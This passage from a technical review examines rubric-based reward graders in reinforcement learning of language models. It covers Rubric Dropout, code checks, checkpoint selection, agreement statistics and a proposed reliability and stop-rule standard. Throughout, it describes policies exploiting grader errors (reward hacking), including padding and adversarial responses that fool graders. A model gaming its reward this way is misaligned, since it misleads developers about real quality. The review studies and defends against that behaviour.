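The low score comes from a 1,000-prompt test that cut answers off after 1,024 tokens. The policy had learned to write long answers, and 97% of them hit the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the policy scored 0.322 on all 3,931 English prompts. The two studies therefore don't conflict about whether training on this grader improves HealthBench scores.

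Liu and colleagues rank GPT-OSS-120B differently against GPT-4o-mini than Mahmoud and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues got a slightly better policy when GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, but GPT-4o-mini also scored the test, and the rescoring by GLM-5.3-Flash did not include the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Their runs also lasted only 100 steps, while the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw with GPT-4o-mini began after step 200, so they could easily have missed the harm a weak grader does later.

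Developers can limit padding without replacing the grader. In the truncated test, adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini reward cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of that gain probably came from answers no longer being cut off.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can more easily learn a trick for satisfying a criterion if that criterion earns points at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, always keeping at least three. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all responses to a prompt in that step, because GRPO compares their scores with each other. The grader still applies every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

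Dropout works by adding noise to the reward, and the noise is largest for responses that depend on one criterion. On average, each criterion's relative influence stays the same. Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If the software drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 3 points for the first response and about 1.2 for the second. An exploit therefore still raises the reward on average, but less dependably. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

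The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, or "proxy", and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, was the "gold" grader. Every 20 training steps, both graded each model's answers to separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The researchers measured the two scores, the gap between them, and "overclaim", the share of criteria that the proxy passes and the gold grader fails.

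Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The table shows percentages for the 8B policies. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak gold | Medicine: late gold | Medicine: late overclaim | Science: peak gold | Science: late gold | Science: late overclaim |
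|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy's gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria made the late score slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than the ordinary reward. The researchers suggest that this weighting concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

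These results call for caution because nearly all come from single runs, and the gain in the one repeated setting did not recur. Dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the 4B medical policy's late gold score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same setting scored 23.1.

Random dropping works less well if several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria reward a clear structure, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so all three are removed 50% of the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, is measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. In the earlier runs of each method, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

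Dropout can also remove the most important criterion. In the fever example, a 50% dropout rate would often remove the requirement to send the baby to a doctor. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they did not test this.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) criticizes dropout for ignoring how the parts of the total score change as the total rises. It proposes splitting the rubric into dimensions and changing how they combine into the reward, and reports less exploitation on chat, science and medical tasks.

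### Giving the grader less to decide

Some criteria in an open-ended task have exact answers even though the whole task doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses code to check these criteria in questions about images. For example, if a criterion requires the response to state the time on a clock, the grader copies the time from the response and a program compares it with the correct time. For criteria that need judgment, such as whether an explanation matches a reference, the grader awards no credit, half credit or full credit.

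The method also limits the grader's input. On the code path, the grader doesn't receive the correct answer, so it can't copy that answer and attribute it to the response. It never receives the image, because with it the grader might work out the answer itself and miss that the response doesn't give one.

To test these safeguards, the researchers built 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each type in the table. The adversarial ones used tricks that had fooled the grader before, such as technical-sounding descriptions in place of an answer. The table shows accuracy on ordinary responses and the false positive rate on each faulty type.

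| Setup | Ordinary accuracy | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was almost the same in every setup, and slightly higher without code checks. A developer who measured only this accuracy would see no reason to use code checks, but without them the grader passed more of the faulty responses that a policy might learn to write.

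Checkable criteria remained vulnerable to adversarial responses even with code checks. With every safeguard in place, the false positive rate on these responses was 21.4% for checkable criteria and 13.7% for criteria that needed judgment. The code compares values exactly, but the grader can still extract a value that the response never gave as its answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three datasets, once with the full method and once with a reward for the final answer alone. The full method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for the final-answer reward and 73.5 for the untrained model. These gains combine the effects of the rubrics, the safeguards and the way the method adds up the criteria, so they don't show how much the safeguards contributed. For both methods, the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on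 the same 15 benchmarks, which makes the trained models' scores somewhat optimistic.

The method requires known correct answers and a grader that can follow a strict output format. The researchers trained their grader on about 18,000 examples labeled by several stronger models, and this raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. In medical rubrics, code could check a dose, such as the 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate in Gunjal and colleagues' example, but not whether "have a word with your doctor if you're worried" counts as a referral.

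### Choosing a checkpoint by an independent measure

A developer can also accept that the grader makes mistakes and keep a checkpoint of the policy from before those mistakes did much harm. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, trained a 4B Qwen3 model on 321 instruction-following prompts for 50 steps, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. Grading cost about $12. The average training score was 0.774 in the first pass through the data, 0.825 in the third and 0.698 in the fifth. On 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, so a developer who kept the final checkpoint would have had a worse model than the original.

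In this run, the decline showed up in the training grader's score. But that score can keep rising when a policy exploits its grader, so developers need a measure the policy hasn't trained on. One option is the log-probability signal proposed by Mahmoud and colleagues, which takes little compute. Another is a stronger grader on separate prompts.

Results in *Rubric Dropout* suggest that the choice of checkpoint can matter more than the training method. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4 late in training. The peak score is somewhat inflated because the researchers identified it afterwards on the same test, but this is unlikely to explain the whole ten-point gap.

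Rao and Callison-Burch chose the step-25 checkpoint from ten checkpoints using the same grader and prompts that they used to report its gain of 0.039 over the starting model. Chance tends to inflate the highest of ten scores. A rough calculation from the published effect size suggests that the best checkpoint would look almost 0.02 better than the starting model even if training had changed nothing. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from both models, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. A safer procedure is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts, then report its score on another set with a grader that wasn't used in training or selection.

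### Comparing the methods

No study tested these methods against one another on the same policy and rubrics, so the sizes of their gains aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Error it can reduce | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two graders | Biases that the graders don't share | HealthBench score of 0.307, between the results for the two graders alone (0.296 and 0.338) | Half of each grader's bias still reaches the policy |
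| Confidence weights, with disputed responses dropped | Unsure ratings and credit that only one grader gives | 0.364 against 0.339 for the best single grader, and still first when another model rescored the answers | Shared errors, and faults that only one grader catches go unpenalized |
| Random dropping of criteria | Errors that the policy exploits through the same criteria at every step | Late gold scores 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 in science for 8B policies | Scores still fall after the peak, and one gain disappeared in a repeat run |
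| Code checks and hidden evidence | Credit for answers that the grader copied or worked out itself | False positives on responses with no final answer fell from about 15% to 11.5% | Wrongly extracted values, and criteria that need judgment |
| Checkpoint chosen by an independent measure | Harm that builds up late in training | 8B science policy at 67.5 at its peak, against 50.4 later | The reward stays wrong, and the second measure may share the grader's errors |

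## How reliable a reward grader should be, and how to show it

Every method in that table leaves some grading error, so developers still have to decide how much they can accept. Content analysts have used fixed cut-offs for decades, and some papers on model graders adopt them.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

In *Content Analysis*, Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These numbers are conventions, and no calculation shows that conclusions become safe at 0.80. Krippendorff argues that the cut-off should depend on how harmful a wrong conclusion would be, and should be much higher when lives depend on the result than when scholars are exploring a topic.

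Landis and Koch proposed labels for ranges of kappa in 1977. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists them as slight (0.01 to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (0.81 to 1.00). Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

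Such caveats are easily lost when people use the numbers in a new field. For example, *RECOM* applies the 0.80 cut-off to agreement between three model graders. Krippendorff's rule assumes that coders work independently, but model graders make many of the same errors, so an alpha of 0.80 between them is weaker evidence of reliability than the same alpha between people.

### Does 0.80 suit a training reward?

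A policy trained on a grader's scores learns to write more of whatever the grader scores too highly, whereas newspaper articles stay the same when a content analyst misreads them.

A grader that is reliable at first can become unreliable as the responses change. The grader that mistook disclaimers for advice to see a doctor started with a J of 0.81. Its kappa would also have been 0.81 if half the responses truly met the criterion, which is high enough for firm conclusions under Krippendorff's rule and "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. But J fell to 0.14 once 95% of the responses that didn't meet the criterion contained a disclaimer.

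A single kappa also permits very different error rates. If a grader passes the right share of criteria overall, then:

false positive rate = (1 − κ) × share truly met

false negative rate = (1 − κ) × share truly unmet

| Criteria truly met | False positives at κ = 0.80 | False negatives at κ = 0.80 | False positives at κ = 0.667 | False negatives at κ = 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 14% | 10% | 23% |
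| 50% | 10% | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | 30% | 3% |

As a policy improves from meeting 30% of criteria to meeting 90%, the grader's false positive rate could triple while kappa stays at 0.80.

For other purposes, 0.80 is too strict. In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, policies still learned despite random errors at a J of 0.7. The physicians who judged HealthBench responses agreed with each other at a kappa of only about 0.36, so a rule that required a kappa of 0.80 with a physician would exclude most other physicians.

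### Comparing the grader with a human colleague

One option is to set the pass mark by how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* counts a grader as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. The graders that passed had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. This test is a poor way to select a reward grader because it would reject one that agreed with people far better than they agree with each other.

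The alternative annotator test avoids that flaw. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator:

1. At least three people and the grader judge the same items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks whether the grader or that person agrees with more of the remaining people.
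3. The grader's advantage probability is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's advantage probability is the share on which they do at least as well as the grader, so ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the grader's probability is higher than the person's minus a margin, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects the results for multiple testing. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

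Suppose three clinicians and a grader judge 100 responses on one criterion, and the researcher compares the grader with the third clinician by how well each matches the other two clinicians. The grader and the third clinician do equally well on 82 responses, the clinician does better on 12, and the grader does better on 6. Counting ties for both, the advantage probabilities are 0.94 for the clinician and 0.88 for the grader. The grader wins this comparison with a margin of 0.2 (t = −3.3) but not with a margin of 0.1 (t = −0.9).

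Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They suggest a larger margin for experts because replacing experts saves more money. The choice of margin can decide the result, since in their experiments nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with margins below 0.05, and nearly all passed with margins above 0.3.

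The suggested margins make sense for a researcher who wants to label data cheaply. They are harder to defend for a reward grader, because the most generous margin would apply in expert fields such as medicine, where saving a doctor's time doesn't make a false positive less harmful. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to choose a smaller margin when mistakes are serious.

The models' results also depended on the question. When they judged photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed on color, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A single pass mark for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

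#### Later versions of the test

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is difficult when experts have little time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples items, draws several human labels for each, replaces one at random with the grader's label and recalculates alpha. The default margin allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the test must show that alpha with the grader included is above 0.56.

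Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed (35%), and 95 passed (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items. They recommend it only if alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because below that the raters agree too little for a grader to preserve their agreement.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, instead test whether agreement stays statistically equivalent when a model replaces a person. Their model passed on film ratings and failed on judgments of political claims. Omar and colleagues point out that a model can fail an equivalence test because it raises agreement.

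*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the alternative annotator test to rubric graders for German law exams. Three people reviewed each of 45 solutions without seeing where it came from. The main grader had a kappa of 0.60 with the human grades, below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. Yet two of the six graders tested were good enough to replace a single human reviewer on human-written solutions. This result wouldn't justify using either grader to train a policy, because a policy's responses are model-written.

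Passing any of these tests shows that a grader agrees with people about as well as another person would, but not whether its remaining errors are false positives or whether a policy could learn to cause them.

### What existing reporting rules require

In 2002 Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken surveyed 200 content analyses and recommended that researchers report reliability for each variable, name the coefficient, and explain how they trained the coders and chose the texts for the test. They also advised against relying on percent agreement alone. Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) that many misconceptions about reliability coefficients persisted.

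For model graders, the closest equivalent is an eleven-item checklist by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. They reviewed 24 papers and found that researchers almost never explained how they handled ties, invalid outputs or refusals to judge. The checklist covers four areas:

- **The measure.** Researchers name the scale first. For yes-or-no verdicts, they report at most one of Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, phi and the Matthews coefficient, because all five are then the same number. They report accuracy together with kappa, and the counts of all four kinds of verdict. If a criterion has only one verdict throughout, they list its counts and mark the coefficient as not available.
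- **Missing verdicts.** They report how often the grader ties, abstains or gives an invalid output, and how they counted those cases. If they leave abstentions out, they report what share of cases remains. If they keep them as a third category, they say how serious each kind of disagreement is.
- **Averaging.** They state whether a result pools all verdicts, averages over criteria or compares whole responses.
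- **Panels.** They report one measure of agreement between the graders, plus the four counts for each grader.

The counts matter because kappa doesn't change if the numbers of false positives and false negatives swap. In one of the paper's examples, a grader correctly passes 40 items, wrongly fails 10, wrongly passes 20 and correctly fails 30. Its false positive rate is 40% and its kappa is 0.40. With 10 false positives and 20 false negatives instead, the false positive rate is 25%, but kappa is still 0.40.

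A grader's abstentions need particular care when the reward is calculated. If the software counts "cannot assess" as "not met", a response loses points on a positive criterion but earns them on a negative one.

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for training studies in which researchers report the grader's exact version and settings. Researchers also report either both error rates or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and test the grader with responses designed to fool it. For the training run, they report a trusted score alongside the reward, both the best and the final checkpoint, and the variation between random seeds. They separately name the grader used for the final evaluation, and release the verdicts and code.

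| | Alternative annotator test | Rao and Callison-Burch | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Yes, with a chosen margin | No | No |
| Human labels | At least three people | Assumes they are reliable | Audited reference labels |
| Separate false positives and false negatives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Significance test | Resampling of whole responses | Interval for the error rates or J |
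| Responses from during training | No | No | Start and end |

None of the three is sufficient for a reward grader. The alternative annotator test gives a decision but does not account for training. The two reporting lists include the right numbers but set no thresholds for them.

### What studies disclose about their graders

Gupta and Joshi conclude that training studies rarely describe the grader in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. Even studies that measure agreement carefully can omit the figures needed to calculate both of the grader's error rates. Goel and colleagues' published figures are sufficient, but Mahmoud and colleagues' shares of all verdicts and the single kappa for GPT-5 mini in the *Rubricon* test are not.

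Studies that compare model coders with human coders can be just as unclear about the humans. Marston and colleagues note that several such studies don't report how they trained the human coders, how well those coders agreed or how they settled disagreements.

### A proposed standard

The parts of the following standard come from the proposals above and the training experiments, but none of these sources proposes all of it.

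1. Two experts who did not write the rubric label each item independently, without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third settles their disagreements. The developer reports the first two experts' alpha before the disagreements are settled.
2. The developer reports results for each criterion. If criteria belong to single prompts, the developer groups similar ones, such as those that require advice to see a doctor.
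3. Each result includes the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the counts behind them.
4. Both rates have 95% intervals. The developer judges the grader by the unfavorable end of the interval.
5. The labeled responses come from the start, middle and end of training. The developer also tests responses designed to fool the grader, such as empty answers and general disclaimers.
6. The developer repeats the check after any change to the grader, its prompt or the rubric, and at fixed points during training.
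7. Before training begins, the developer writes down the error rates that will stop it.

Krippendorff's cut-offs fit the first requirement well, because he made them for people who code a fixed set of texts. If the experts' alpha on a criterion is below 0.667, the developer should clarify the criterion before using the experts' labels to evaluate the grader.

Double-coding is worthwhile because a few wrong labels can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 criteria are truly met, and the grader is wrong on 5% of both met and unmet ones. A single expert who is also wrong on 5% of each will mark 320 as unmet, but 35 of these are truly met. The grader will correctly pass about 33 of the 35 and wrongly pass about 14 of the other 285, so its false positive rate will appear to be 15% instead of 5%. With two such experts and a third to settle disagreements, it will appear to be 6.5%,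 assuming the experts' mistakes are independent.

The deliberately misleading responses also need regular updates. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. In another study, researchers retrained graders to resist known tricks, but a new search found other tricks that still worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

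#### Setting the limits

At a minimum, the whole interval for J should be above zero for every criterion, because a criterion with a negative J trains the policy in the wrong direction.

The rubric's weights can set a stricter limit. In the fever example, the doctor criterion has a weight of 5 and the warning-signs criterion has a weight of 3. Random errors multiply each weight by that criterion's J, so the doctor criterion keeps the greater influence only if its J is more than three-fifths of the warning-signs criterion's J. If the grader judged warning signs perfectly, the doctor criterion would need a J above 0.6.

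This calculation doesn't cover errors that the policy can exploit, so developers also need a limit on the false positive rate. For a criterion with a negative weight, the limit should apply to false negatives. The right limit depends on how much harm an undeserved reward could do, and no experiment has established a safe value.

### How many verdicts to label

To estimate an error rate r to within a margin e with 95% confidence, a developer needs about this many examples:

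n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ e²

For a false positive rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is about 456 truly unmet criteria. If 30% of criteria are unmet, experts have to label about 456 ÷ 0.3 = 1,520 verdicts to get that many.

Verdicts on the same response are not independent, because one misreading can affect several criteria. With m criteria per response and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the sample has to grow by the same factor that reduces a panel's effective votes:

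1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten criteria and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the total rises to about 2,890 verdicts, or 289 responses.

| Margin around a 5% rate | Unmet criteria | Verdicts if 30% are unmet | Verdicts with the factor of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,825 | 6,080 | 11,560 |
| 2 points | 456 | 1,520 | 2,890 |
| 3 points | 203 | 680 | 1,280 |
| 5 points | 73 | 240 | 460 |

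The last column gives conservative estimates. False positives can occur only on unmet criteria, and the average response here has three. If every response had exactly three, the factor would be 1.2 and about 1,820 verdicts would be enough. Unmet criteria tend to cluster in poor responses, so the true requirement is probably between that number and the one in the table.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt adds little information about a grader's reliability. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker's failures were correlated at 0.53 across eight responses to a prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of this. At that correlation, eight responses provide about as much information as 1.7 responses to different prompts.

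The RuVerBench labeling took 12 minutes per item. At that rate, labeling 2,890 verdicts would take about 580 hours, and making a separate, equally precise estimate for each of ten groups of criteria would take ten times as long. Most developers will therefore have to reserve the narrow margin for criteria where a mistake could do serious harm. Marston and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating human oversight on the categories where miscoding would have the worst consequences.

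A smaller test can still rule out a high error rate. If the grader correctly rejects all 59 independent examples that don't meet the criterion, the developer can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 5%. A single false positive would make the result inconclusive.

Finding enough unmet criteria takes more labeling as the policy improves. If only 10% of criteria are unmet late in training, developers need to label about 4,560 verdicts to find 456 unmet criteria, and more if errors are correlated. They can find unmet criteria faster by labeling more of the cases that a second grader rejects, but they then have to weight the results to correct for this selection, or they will miss errors that both graders make.

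If developers also use the error rates to estimate the share of criteria that the policy truly meets, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* provides a confidence interval for that estimate. The interval accounts for the limited number of both human labels and test responses, and the paper includes a method for selecting which labels to collect so that the interval is narrower.

### A rule for when to stop

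Suppose a developer sets a 15% ceiling on false positives for the criterion "sends the user to a doctor". At each check, experts label responses to different prompts until they have 200 that meet the criterion and 200 that don't.

| | Start of training | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet criteria passed | 16 of 200 | 44 of 200 |
| Met criteria failed | 20 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
| False positive rate (95% interval) | 8% (4% to 12%) | 22% (16% to 28%) |
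| False negative rate | 10% | 8% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Training can begin because the whole interval at the start is below the 15% ceiling. At the later checkpoint, the whole interval is above the ceiling, so the developer stops training and returns to the last checkpoint that passed. If an interval includes 15%, the developer pauses and labels more responses.

A developer who looked only at kappa might have continued, because 0.70 is still "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale and is high enough for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

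Human labeling is slow, so the developer also needs a faster signal between checks. A reasonable rule is to pause the run if the training reward rises at two checkpoints in a row while an independent grader's score falls. The independent grader may share the training grader's errors, so it can't replace the human check.

### Should every grader meet the same threshold?

The strongest argument against a universal threshold is that accuracy only roughly predicts training outcomes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist grader that did worse than specialized reward models on a benchmark but trained better policies. They also describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than a common alternative, yet improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical prompts with their strong grader, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

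Researchers disagree about which error matters most. Gupta and Joshi found that some advise developers to prioritize precision, the share of passed criteria that are truly met, while others advise maximizing J.

A high threshold may also be unreachable in fields where experts disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 people graded the same 15 German law exams. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average. A fixed threshold would also tempt developers to delete disputed criteria, even important ones.

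Without a common minimum, however, developers can choose a reliability coefficient and cut-off that their grader already meets. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, saw a similar problem in content analysis, where researchers had so many coefficients available that they didn't know which to use. They proposed Krippendorff's alpha as the standard because it suits many kinds of data.

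For reward graders, common measurements would help more than a common pass mark. If every developer tested its grader on the policy's own responses and reported both error rates with intervals, outsiders could compare graders and apply their own limits. A positive J and reliable human labels are modest enough to require of everyone. Beyond that, developers can set different limits on error rates and explain them. A 20% false positive rate might be acceptable for "uses a friendly tone", but it would be very hard to justify for "tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby the same day".
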